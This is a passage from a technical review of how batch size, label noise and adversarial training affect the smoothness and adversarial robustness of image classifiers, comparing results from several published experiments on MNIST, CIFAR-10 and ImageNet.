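Increasing the batch at a fixed learning rate lowers $\eta/B$, which most theories of batch noise treat as the important quantity. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, tested whether the ratio matters more than the batch size itself. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, for 100 epochs each, in three ways:

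- with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum;
- with $\eta/B$ fixed at 0.00015625, which gives a learning rate of 0.01 at batch 64 and 0.16 at batch 1,024;
- with momentum 0.9 and a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and halves every five epochs, to imitate Yao and colleagues.

The third set of runs reproduced the earlier trend. As batch size increased, curvature rose and both clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM fell. The accuracies under attack differed from the original ones, though, and the runs may not have matched the original training exactly. Yao and colleagues describe the schedule used in these runs for a separate experiment on adversarial training, whereas in their comparison of batch sizes they trained until the loss reached a threshold.

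When Kamath and colleagues held the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant, the trend nearly disappeared. Clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM and PGD, and the largest eigenvalue all varied little with batch size. Large batches therefore do not necessarily make a network less robust, at least over the range they tested. The result also fits the diffusion theory of SGD, in which raising the learning rate and batch size together has little effect.

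One network, trained on Fashion-MNIST at a fixed learning rate, was an exception to the link between curvature and robustness. At larger batch sizes, it had higher curvature but also higher accuracy under both FGSM and PGD. This is a single case, and the perturbation size of 0.3 was large, but it shows that a rising Hessian eigenvalue doesn't always mean falling robustness.

Scaling the learning rate with the batch size fails when batches are too large. Yao and colleagues tried it on their main CIFAR-10 network. At 8,000 examples per batch, clean accuracy was 75%, about the same as without scaling. At 10,000 and above, it was 10%, no better than guessing, while the network trained without scaling still reached 76% at 10,000.

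### Smaller batches and smoother functions

Two other groups measured the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss gradient, and both found that smaller batches gave smoother functions. Ma and Ying did this in their experiments comparing weight gradients with input gradients. They varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate (0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.05 for CIFAR-100) and, in separate runs, varied the learning rate at a batch size of 20. Both gradients tended to be small in solutions found with small batches or large learning rates.

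Ma and Ying trained for 100,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on CIFAR-100, so that the networks would finish close to a global minimum. Each dataset had only 2,000 to 5,000 images. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also computed higher moments of the two gradients, which were still strongly correlated in most cases. This is useful because batch size enters their stability bounds only through the higher moments.

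Dherin and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. They used eight batch sizes from 8 to 1,024, with three runs for each, at a learning rate of 0.2 for 100,000 steps. All the networks reached a training loss of about zero. Smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. The same was true on MNIST for fully connected networks with six hidden layers.

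Dherin and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison under more realistic conditions. Smaller batches again gave lower geometric complexity with momentum of 0.9. The same was true, with noisier measurements, in runs that combined weight decay, randomly flipped images and a gradually falling learning rate. With Adam, however, batch size had no clear effect. They suggest that Adam may interfere with the effect of batch noise because it rescales each gradient separately.

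Neither group ran adversarial attacks on the networks in its batch-size comparisons. This omission matters especially for geometric complexity, because larger scores raise it without making a network easier to fool. With two-class cross-entropy, a loss of 0.001 on every example corresponds to a margin of about 7, and a loss of 0.000001 to a margin of about 14. Both losses look like zero on a plot, but if the networks differ only in scale, the second has four times the geometric complexity. Large batches give less noisy gradients, so they may well reach a lower loss in the same number of steps.

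Ma and Ying's theory uses squared loss, which removes most of this ambiguity. Once a network fits the labels under squared loss, its outputs on the training images equal fixed targets, so it cannot lower the loss further by scaling up its outputs. A smaller input gradient then means a larger estimated distance to the decision boundary, at least near the training images. The smaller experiment is therefore more informative on this point.

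### What else changes with batch size

No experiment can vary the batch size and keep everything else the same. Let $S$ be the number of steps, $E$ the number of epochs and $n$ the number of training examples. The product $T = \eta S$ is the training time, meaning how long gradient flow would have to run to cover the same total step length. Since $S = nE/B$,

$$T = \frac{\eta}{B}\, n E$$

If $\eta/B$ changes, then either the training time or the number of epochs has to change too. The experiments made different choices:

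| Experiment | Learning rate | $\eta/B$ as the batch grows | Epochs as the batch grows | Training time as the batch grows | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Not given | Unknown | Until loss is at most 0.001 | Unknown | FGSM |
| Kamath and colleagues, fixed rate | Fixed | Falls | Fixed | Falls | FGSM, PGD |
| Kamath and colleagues, fixed ratio | Rises | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | FGSM, PGD |
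| Ma and Ying | Fixed | Falls | Rises | Fixed | None |
| Dherin and colleagues | Fixed | Falls | Rises | Fixed | None |

Kamath and colleagues trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, so in their fixed-rate runs, 100 epochs took 62,500 steps at batch size 64 but only about 3,900 at batch size 1,024. At a learning rate of 0.01, the training times (learning rate times number of steps) are 625 and 39. The large-batch network may therefore be less robust simply because it is undertrained. Clean accuracy also fell at larger batch sizes, as we would expect from undertraining.

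Holding $\eta/B$ constant gives both networks the same training time, 625. But it also gives them the same level of SGD noise, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the noise or the training time caused the original fall.

The momentum results have the same ambiguity. At a fixed learning rate, more momentum generally lowered curvature and improved accuracy, both on clean images and under FGSM. Momentum of 0.9 eventually makes steps about ten times longer, which increases the effective noise but also lets the weights move further in the same number of epochs. At a constant ratio, momentum made much less difference.

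Undertraining is less likely to explain Yao and colleagues' results, because every CIFAR-10 network fitted all the training labels and had roughly the same clean accuracy. Their stopping rule lets them compare networks that fit the data equally well, which is probably the right comparison for interpolating networks. They state that training conditions were the same for every batch size, but they don't report the learning rates, which makes it hard to relate the results to theory.

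The number of training steps cannot explain the smoothness results of Dherin and colleagues either, since it was 20,000 at every batch size. However, the number of passes through the data rose from 16 at batch size 8 to 2,048 at batch size 1,024. The extra passes give large-batch networks more opportunity to fit every example and increase their scores.

The fixed-ratio runs make it unlikely that batch size matters by itself, and the fixed-time runs suggest that lower noise gives steeper functions. The experiments do not include a comparison of adversarial accuracy in which $\eta/B$ varies, training time stays fixed and the networks fit the data equally well.

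### Stronger attacks could narrow the gap

At this perturbation size, the fall in accuracy from 30% for the batch-16 network to 4% for the batch-2,048 network was measured with FGSM, a weak attack that gives only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. A stronger attack could lower the small-batch network's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points but the large-batch network's by at most 4, so in principle the whole difference could disappear.

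Yao and colleagues report that using a ten-step version of FGSM made no difference in their batch-size experiments, but it made a large difference elsewhere in the paper. On a third CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations of 0.02, FGSM reduced accuracy to 15% and the ten-step attack reduced it to 4%. On MNIST, the ten-step attack was weaker than the single step, reducing accuracy to 77% compared with 60%. An iterated attack should normally do at least as well as a single step, so this one may have been poorly tuned.

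Kamath and colleagues also saw robustness fall under PGD as batch size grew. This is some reassurance, but PGD follows the loss gradient too, so gradient masking can also affect it. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient doesn't weaken them by itself. But if a network is extremely confident, rounding errors can distort the gradient or turn it into zero. AutoAttack would be a better test than either attack.

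*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) studies how training settings, including batch size, momentum and weight decay, affect two kinds of attack that work without access to the network's internals. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates images that fool a different network and tries them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits images to the target and adjusts them according to its outputs.

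The paper's momentum results show that a training setting can affect robustness to query and transfer attacks in opposite ways. For a single centrally trained model, raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered accuracy under the query attack from 29% to 17% but raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 4%. Clean accuracy fell from 95% to 84%. Varying momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 barely changed any of these accuracies. A finding that small batches help against FGSM may therefore not hold for other attacks.

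"Robust" can also be misread here, because 2025 work on training language models with small batches uses it to describe how well training tolerates different learning rates and other settings, not resistance to adversarial inputs.

### Batch normalisation and the choice of optimiser

With batch normalisation, batch size affects the network's calculations as well as its gradient noise, which complicates comparisons. When batches are small, the mean and variance used for rescaling are noisy. Both CIFAR-10 networks in Yao and colleagues' batch-size tables used batch normalisation. Their MNIST network did not, and its robustness also fell as batch size grew, so batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

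Earlier work had found that batch normalisation makes networks more vulnerable, and that replacing it with Fixup, a way of choosing the starting weights, makes them considerably more robust. *Reducing Adversarial Vulnerability through Adaptive Training Batch Size* reports that smaller batches improved the robustness of Fixup networks further, but that reducing the batch size from 128 to 8 made training a 56-layer residual network up to ten times slower.

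The proposed remedy is to start with small batches and gradually increase the batch size. The later increase should do little harm if noise early in training determines which region the weights reach. But Andreyev and Beneventano found that curvature rose again when they increased the batch size partway through training, which suggests that some of the benefit of starting with small batches could be lost.

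The optimiser may matter as much as the batch size. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, 2023) compared networks trained by SGD with those trained by Adam and similar methods. The networks had similar accuracy on clean images, but the SGD networks were far more robust to perturbations and had smaller Lipschitz constants.

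To study the cause, Ma trained linear models on three-dimensional inputs with gradient descent and with a variant that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a simple stand-in for adaptive methods. Both methods produced models with almost no error on clean data but different adversarial error, which Ma traces to the norm of the weights. This difference can arise without batch noise, so an experiment that changes both the optimiser and the batch size cannot show that batch noise caused a change in robustness.

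## Experiments: what label noise does to smoothness and adversarial error

In theory, fresh label noise leads SGD to flatter minima, while fixed wrong labels make a network easier to attack once it has memorised them. Experiments on image classifiers support both claims. Damian and colleagues measured curvature and test accuracy under fresh noise, and Sanyal and colleagues attacked networks that had memorised fixed noise. Until a network has had time to memorise the wrong labels, fixed noise affects training much as fresh noise does.

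### Escaping poor solutions with fresh noise

Damian and colleagues started SGD from two solutions where ordinary SGD would get stuck. Both were ResNet-18 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but did badly on new images. They trained the first with full-batch gradient descent, and it had a test accuracy of 76%. They made the second memorise random labels before training it on the true ones. Its test accuracy was only 48%, so the memorisation still hurt the network after the random labels had been replaced.

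Training then continued from each solution using SGD with batches of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2 at every step. It used no weight decay or data augmentation (such as randomly mirrored images), so neither could help the network escape. The Hessian trace fell and test accuracy rose, with a strong correlation between the two. The network matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights when it started from the full-batch solution, and came within 1% of that accuracy when it started from the 48% solution. Larger learning rates strengthened the effect, as the theory predicts, and momentum improved the results further.

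The network recovered from a bad start, but only to the level of ordinary SGD. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fresh noise can repair a poor solution than that it improves on normal training.

Large scores can also lower the trace under cross-entropy, but they probably don't explain the drop here. Randomly flipping labels shrinks very confident scores, which by itself would raise the trace. The drop is more likely due to smaller weight gradients.

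Damian and colleagues did not measure input gradients or adversarial error. Smaller weight gradients lower the upper bound on the input gradient, but that bound also depends on the first layer's weights, which label noise can change.

### Label smoothing and its apparent robustness

Label smoothing is the averaged form of fresh label flipping, and it shows how misleading a weak attack can be. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, it replaces each label with a fixed mixture that puts weight $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ on the correct class and $\alpha/K$ on every other class. Before each training step, fresh label flipping instead has probability $\alpha$ of replacing the label with a class drawn at random from all $K$. Both methods have the same average loss, but only flipping adds noise. Damian and colleagues call their flipping algorithm "SGD with Label Smoothing", which makes the two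 easy to confuse.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a large Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without smoothing. PGD reduced the accuracy of the ordinary network from 95% to 0%, but the smoothed network kept 75%. This looked better than adversarial training, which costs far more computation. They then tried stronger attacks, all with perturbations of up to 8/255:

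| Attack | Accuracy with label smoothing | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.2% | 51.1% |
| MultiTargeted, which aims at a different wrong class at each restart | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| ODI, which restarts from points with varied outputs | 0.15% | 49.1% |

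The smoothed network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.15%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was about two percentage points lower under the strongest attack than under the 20-step PGD attack.

The results of the weaker attacks were already suspicious, because 20-step PGD was less effective than both 10-step PGD and single-step FGSM. More steps should normally make an attack more effective, as they did slightly against the adversarially trained network.

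Smoothing keeps the scores close together. Fu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.9$, the value that did best against PGD. With ten classes, this gives the correct class a weight of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09, so the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.19/0.09) \approx 0.75$. The scores ranged from about $-0.08$ to 0.7, compared with $-5$ to 15 without smoothing. If input gradients shrank in the same proportion, geometric complexity fell by a factor of more than 600, with almost no gain in robustness.

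Smaller scores alone would not have stopped PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The choice of loss does not explain the failure either, because PGD with a margin-based loss left accuracy at 74%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the gradient often points away from any decision boundary the attack could reach. Attacks that tried new starting points or larger steps did much better, which is consistent with this explanation. The smoothed network also failed against adversarial images made for an ordinary network.

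PGD began to fail noticeably only when the smoothing factor exceeded 0.3. Damian and colleagues flipped labels at a rate equivalent to a factor of about 0.2, so masking may be milder there. But fresh flips limit the scores in the same way as smoothing, so a fair test of a network trained with them would need attacks with varied restarts.

### Fixed noise before memorisation

Dherin and colleagues measured smoothness directly in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a six-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST, with between 0% and 25% of the labels wrong. Geometric complexity fell as the share of wrong labels rose, meaning the networks became smoother. This seems to contradict the theory of fixed noise. They justify the result with the theory of Blanc and colleagues, which concerns labels perturbed afresh at every step. But they mislabelled the images before training, so the noise in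 their experiment was fixed.

Memorising these labels should have made the networks steeper. The results probably don't show this because geometric complexity was recorded when test accuracy was highest, not at the end of training. Networks tend to fit correct labels first, and with many wrong labels test accuracy often peaks before memorisation is complete. The CIFAR-10 runs were also fairly short, at 100,000 steps with batches of 16, or 32 passes through the data. The measured networks had therefore probably learned the classes without memorising most of the wrong labels.

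Until a network memorises a wrong label, its residual on that example stays large. The example then adds to the batch noise at every pass, and SGD's finite steps penalise large weight gradients more strongly. Dherin and colleagues used batches of only 16 and 32, which would amplify the effect. Their result may therefore show that label noise smooths the network even when it is not redrawn at each step.

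But the scale of the scores could produce a similar result. Suppose that a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes, and that the network cannot memorise them. Cross-entropy is then lowest at a margin of

$$\log\frac{9(1-p)}{p}$$

which is 5.1 for $p = 5\%$ and 3.3 for $p = 25\%$. If the extra noise only shrank all the scores in this proportion, geometric complexity would fall by 59% and the network would be exactly as easy to fool. Dividing geometric complexity by the squared margin would help to separate this from a real change in shape.

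Accuracy may also peak earlier when more labels are wrong. Geometric complexity generally grows as a network fits its data, so measuring it earlier would give a lower value.

### Attacks on networks that memorise wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues designed toy-MNIST, a problem that let them control whether memorisation was possible. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the pixels. They flipped a share of the labels once and trained a four-layer network, aiming for zero training error. Then they attacked it with 400 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 64/255, or about 0.25.

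With little pixel noise, all copies of a digit were nearly identical, and the network could not fit opposite labels for them. Training error stayed high, but test error and adversarial error were low. With more pixel noise, the network could distinguish the copies and memorised the flipped labels. Test error rose, and adversarial error rose much more. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, test error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise rates while adversarial error rose considerably.

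The case with little pixel noise is a useful control because nearly identical images with conflicting labels have almost the same effect on training as labels that change at every step. The low adversarial error in this case is some evidence that label noise does little harm when a network cannot memorise it. It doesn't show that such noise improves robustness, because two tight clusters of images are already easy to classify robustly.

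Sanyal and colleagues present the other case as consistent with their lower bound on adversarial error, but the argument behind that bound cannot apply at $\sigma^2 = 1$, because it assumes that an attacker can move an ordinary image onto a mislabelled one. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than 0.25 at about 86% of their pixels, which is far too much for an attacker to turn one into the other. Memorisation must have raised adversarial error in some other way. The network may have extended each wrong label over a wide region, or it may have needed large weights on the pixel noise, which an attacker can exploit at any input.

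They also projected the network's internal representation, the activations just before its last layer, into two dimensions. When an attack made the network mistake a 0 for a 1, the altered image usually lay close to the 0s that had been mislabelled as 1s. This closeness is in the representation, not the pixels, so the simple argument still fails. But it links the successful attacks to the memorised errors, which the rise in adversarial error alone could not do.

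Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to some of the training images in the full MNIST dataset and trained a convolutional network for 60 epochs in batches of 128. About a tenth of the relabeled images kept the correct label by chance. Adversarial error under 20-step PGD again rose sharply with the noise rate, while natural error rose much more slowly.

Paleka and Sanyal saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet121, a 121-layer image classifier. In their plot, adversarial error reached 80% at a perturbation size of 0.001 with 70% label noise and 0.004 with 10%. The larger perturbation is about one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

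Fu and colleagues found that PGD with the usual perturbation size of 8/255 already fools an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every image, so wrong labels could hardly increase the adversarial error at that size. On this dataset, label noise mainly reduces the size of the perturbation that an attacker needs. Correcting all the wrong labels would therefore not make an ordinary network robust.

More detailed labels may slightly reduce adversarial error. Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and added up its scores within each broader category. This network had lower adversarial error on the broad categories than one trained on them directly, at every perturbation size.

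### Early stopping

Networks take longer to fit wrong labels than correct ones, so stopping early can prevent much of the memorisation. In one toy-MNIST run, Sanyal and colleagues found that by iteration 20 the network classified the correctly labelled training images well but had not fitted the flipped labels. By iteration 160 it had memorised all the flipped labels, and many more attacks succeeded. The comparison uses the same network and data, but more than memorisation changes between iterations 20 and 160, so a network trained equally long on clean labels would be a useful control.

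Gamba and colleagues tracked smoothness over a much longer period, in convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomly changed. The empirical Lipschitz constant starts near zero because a network with small random weights computes an almost constant function. In the convolutional networks, it rose during roughly the first 100 epochs while test error fell quickly. This early rise is not a sign of memorisation, because a network has to become steeper to learn anything.

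After that, the outcome depended on network size. In networks barely large enough to fit the training set, the constant kept rising as they slowly fitted the remaining examples, and test error got worse. Once training error is below the share of wrong labels, reducing it further requires memorising some of those labels. For these networks, stopping near epoch 100 would have avoided the extra steepness and the loss of accuracy.

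Deciding when to stop training is harder if the goal is robustness. Stopping when accuracy on clean held-out images is highest could be too late, because in the toy-MNIST experiment clean test error could stay near zero while adversarial error was already substantial. Measuring accuracy under attack on held-out images would be safer, though it would take more compute.

### Network width

Large networks can memorise wrong labels with a smaller increase in steepness than networks just large enough to fit them. In the experiments of Gamba and colleagues with 20% noise, the empirical Lipschitz constant peaked at the smallest width that fitted every label, which was about 14 feature maps in the first layer for the convolutional networks and 5 for the residual ones. A convolutional network of width 16 has about 99,000 weights, so the convolutional networks peaked at fewer than 100,000 weights for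 49,000 training images. Vision transformers showed the same pattern.

Wider networks reached zero training error in fewer epochs, and their Lipschitz constant levelled off at a lower value. In most layers, their weights also moved less during training, relative to their initial size. Gamba and colleagues suggest that a large network can fit the data with a small change to its weights, which keeps the function simple. Their upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant peaked at about the same width.

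Gamba and colleagues found the same trend in every noise setting they tried, including CIFAR-100 without added wrong labels, so label noise is not the only cause of this peak. Their comparison is between networks of different widths, so it does not measure how much steeper wrong labels make a network of a given width.

When a fifth of the labels are wrong, averaging over the training points in the empirical Lipschitz constant hides steepness at the wrongly labelled points less than usual. If the Jacobian norm is 10 at those points and 1 elsewhere, the root mean square is 4.6. The fall in the constant therefore suggests that wide networks memorise wrong labels less harmfully. Only an adversarial attack could confirm this, because the network may be steep between the training points, where the constant doesn't measure it.

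### Human mistakes and uniform noise

Most of these experiments use uniform noise, in which every image is equally likely to get a wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal compared it with human labelling mistakes, using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which three annotators labelled each image and the majority decided. About 9% of the resulting CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong.

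For each dataset, they trained ResNet-34 until it fitted every label in three versions of the training set: one with the original labels, one with human labels, and one with uniform noise at the same rate as the human errors. Then they attacked the networks with PGD at a range of perturbation sizes. On both datasets, uniform noise led to higher adversarial error than human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, where both noisy versions had 4,500 wrong labels, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, while uniform noise clearly reduced robustness.

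Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is that people tend to mislabel atypical images. As evidence, they report that the images people mislabelled in CIFAR-10 had higher memorisation scores on average. This score measures how much the loss on an image increases when that image is left out of training.

The comparison does not isolate this explanation, because human errors also differ from random ones in which wrong label they assign. People tend to confuse similar classes, and memorising "dog" for an odd-looking cat may distort the network less than memorising "ship" for a typical one. Giving random wrong labels to the images that people mislabelled would separate the two explanations.

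### Batch size under label noise

Larger batches can help a network ignore wrong labels, because random errors partly cancel when SGD averages over more examples. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, studied this effect at extreme noise rates. "Robust" in their title refers to accuracy on ordinary test images. They kept a full set of correct labels and added many randomly labelled examples for each one:

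| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (correct class among the top five) |

In the MNIST case, only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, and guessing would give 10.1.

This noise was fixed, but the networks could not memorise all of it because Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images many times with different labels. The noise therefore acted much like fresh noise, as in Blanc and colleagues' duplicated dataset. In a smaller MNIST test, Rolnick and colleagues gave the random labels to new images instead. Accuracy was essentially the same, although a network could in principle memorise these labels.

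They describe heavy noise as reducing the effective batch size. With 20 random labels for each correct one, a batch of 128 contains about six reliably labelled examples, and with 100 random labels it contains about one. The randomly labelled examples roughly cancel out, leaving a weak signal. They conclude that larger batches can partly compensate for the noise, and that the learning rate should rise and fall with the effective batch size. They trained with AdaDelta, which adapts the step length for each weight, so the best settings for plain SGD may differ.

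This advice works against smoothness, because at a fixed learning rate a larger batch weakens the drift towards flat minima. A batch size chosen for the best accuracy with noisy labels may therefore be a poor choice for finding a flat solution.

Sorting the experiments by the kind of noise, and by whether the network memorised it, removes most of the apparent conflicts between them:

| Experiment | Noise | Memorised? | Result | Attack |
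|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damian and colleagues | Fresh | Not possible | Lower Hessian trace, better test accuracy | None |
| Fu and colleagues | Averaged, with no randomness | No wrong labels to memorise | Robust to PGD, not to better attacks | Several |
| Rolnick and colleagues | Fixed, with conflicting copies | Not fully possible | High test accuracy | None |
| Dherin and colleagues | Fixed | Probably not much | Lower geometric complexity | None |
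| Sanyal and colleagues, little pixel noise | Fixed | No | Low adversarial error | PGD |
| Sanyal and colleagues, more pixel noise | Fixed | Yes | Adversarial error rises faster than test error | PGD |
| Gamba and colleagues | Fixed | Yes, if wide enough | Lipschitz constant peaks, then falls with width | None |
| Paleka and Sanyal | Fixed | Yes | Human errors less harmful than uniform ones | PGD |

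Batch noise differed between these experiments too. Dherin and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 with a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch size of 16, so $\eta/B$ was about 0.0003. Gamba and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 128 and momentum of 0.9. Even after multiplying by ten to account for momentum, their ratio was about 40 times smaller. Batch noise, as well as memorisation, may therefore have contributed to the low geometric complexity in one experiment and the rising Lipschitz constant in the other.

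When a network memorises wrong labels, a small batch size may be best. In Jastrzębski and colleagues' runs with memorised random labels, a higher $\eta/B$ went with flatter minima and better accuracy. At a fixed learning rate, that favours smaller batches, whereas Rolnick and colleagues recommend larger ones. Both can be right, because a network that cannot fit the wrong labels has to average them out, which is easier with large batches. If it does fit them all, it can do so in many ways, and noisier training seems to lead it to a flatter minimum.

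## Batch size and label noise in adversarial training

In standard training, any robustness is a side effect of how SGD reaches a solution. Adversarial training asks for it directly. Before each update, an attack such as PGD perturbs every image in the batch, and SGD then takes its step on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels. The training loss becomes

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell_i(\theta;\, x_i+\delta)$$

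If each pixel can change by at most a small $\epsilon$, then, as Xu and Zhang (2024) show in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, this is approximately

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x \ell_i\|_1$$

The adversarial training loss penalises steepness at every batch size, so gradient noise has less effect on smoothness. In Yao and colleagues' standard training, accuracy under attack fell by 27 percentage points from the smallest batch to the largest. In adversarial training with a suitable learning rate, changing the batch size usually shifts this accuracy by one or two points.

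### Comparisons of batch sizes

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer residual network on ImageNet for 110 epochs. Their training attack took 30 steps of PGD and could change each pixel by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They tested the network with 2,000-step PGD attacks, each aimed at a random class. Accuracy under attack was 42.0% with a batch size of 512, 43.1% with 1,024, 43.3% with 2,048, 42.2% with their default of 4,096, and 41.9% with 8,192.

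The best batch size was in the middle of the range, about one point better than the default. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular class, are easier to resist than untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong class, so these networks' accuracy under the usual untargeted attacks is probably much lower.

Two groups ran similar comparisons on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a 28-layer Wide-ResNet and tested it with a strong mixture of attacks, including parts of AutoAttack. They also trained it with 500,000 extra images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 and a 34-layer Wide-ResNet for 110 epochs and tested them with ten steps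 of PGD. They either kept the learning rate at 0.1 or scaled it in proportion to the batch size. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent:

| Batch size | Gowal, CIFAR-10 only | Gowal, extra images | Pang, ResNet-18, fixed rate | Pang, ResNet-18, scaled rate | Pang, Wide-ResNet, fixed rate | Pang, Wide-ResNet, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | – | – | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
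| 128 | 50.8 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| 256 | 50.7 | 57.6 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 56.1 |
| 512 | 51.7 | 57.8 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| 1,024 | 50.6 | 58.4 | – | – | – | – |

Without extra images, Gowal and colleagues gained 0.9 points of accuracy by increasing the batch size from 128 to 512. Ten networks trained at batch size 128 had a spread of only 0.23 points, so the gain is probably not pure chance. But accuracy at 256 and 1,024 was no better than at 128, so 512 looks more like an isolated good result than the top of a smooth curve. With the extra images, accuracy kept rising with batch size up to 1,024, the largest they tried, so the best size may be larger.

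Pang and colleagues found that a batch size of 128 worked best for both networks. With a scaled learning rate, robust accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 points lower at the other sizes. With a fixed rate, the differences were much larger, and the Wide-ResNet's robust accuracy fell by 6.4 points between batch sizes of 128 and 512. Its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.3%, so the large-batch network doesn't look undertrained in the ordinary sense. This drop in robust accuracy is the closest parallel in adversarial training to the large-batch effect in standard training, and scaling the learning rate removed most of it.

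It is less clear that $\eta/B$ explains the other differences. Gowal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for batches of 128 and 256, then scaled it up for larger ones. Going from 128 to 256 therefore halved $\eta/B$, yet robust accuracy barely changed without extra images. Going from 256 to 512 kept the ratio constant, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. If gradient noise were the main influence, we would expect the first increase in batch size to change accuracy more than the second.

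Other training settings matter more than batch size. Gowal and colleagues lost five points when they removed weight decay, and Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay value could lose more than seven. Xie and Yuille gained 4.5 points by deepening their network from 152 layers to 638. A difference in batch size between two papers is therefore unlikely to distort a comparison of their defences by much, provided the learning rates suit the batches.

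### Why the best size might be intermediate

Gowal and colleagues suggest that batch size could matter in three ways. Larger batches give less noisy gradients and more precise batch normalisation statistics, and they may improve the adversarial images that the network trains on.

Batch normalisation makes adversarial training depend on batch size. During training it uses the current batch's statistics, and at test time it uses averages collected over many batches. In the usual form of adversarial training, the attack also uses the current batch's statistics, which shift as the attack perturbs the images. The effect of perturbing one image then depends partly on the other images in the batch. With a small batch, the attack may exploit chance features of that batch instead of weaknesses that the network will have at test time. A larger batch should reduce this problem, but it also reduces gradient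 noise, so an intermediate batch size could be best.

The quality of the training attack matters. Gowal and colleagues got 33% robust accuracy when they trained with one attack step and 51% with 16. But the flaw that batch statistics introduce into the attack seems to be small. Pang and colleagues trained six kinds of network with batches of 128, using either the current batch's statistics or the running averages during the attack. The choice changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. It could matter more with smaller batches, which they did not test.

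Xie and Yuille found a larger effect in the training updates. In some parts of their ImageNet network, the variance within a batch still differed from the collected average late in training. Using the collected averages in the last ten epochs raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. They used this correction when comparing batch sizes, so it may have reduced the harm from imprecise statistics in that comparison.

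The contents of a batch can matter far more than its size. When Xie and Yuille trained on clean and perturbed images together, robust accuracy fell to 20.9%. The two kinds of image produce different activation statistics, and a single set fits neither well. Giving each kind its own normalisation layers raised robust accuracy to 38.3%. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which normalises each image separately, gave 39.0%.

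The best batch size also seems to grow with the amount of data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on millions of artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. After searching for good settings, they chose a batch size of 1,024 for datasets of up to 10 million images and 2,048 for larger ones. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.3 for the smaller datasets to 0.1 for 300 million images, so $\eta/B$ fell by a factor of six.

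One possible reason is that a network has less opportunity to memorise individual images when it trains on each of them only once or a few times, so less gradient noise may be enough to prevent memorisation. However, the experiments also differ in their networks and attacks, so this pattern is plausible but not established.

### Ignoring wrong labels, and rare images with them

Memorised wrong labels make a standard network easier to attack because each one creates a region of the wrong class. Adversarial training makes such labels harder to memorise because the network has to predict the label for every input within $\epsilon$ of the image. If two images with different labels are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, some input lies within $\epsilon$ of both, so no classifier can fit both labels robustly. A standard network could still fit both if its output changed steeply enough between the two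 images.

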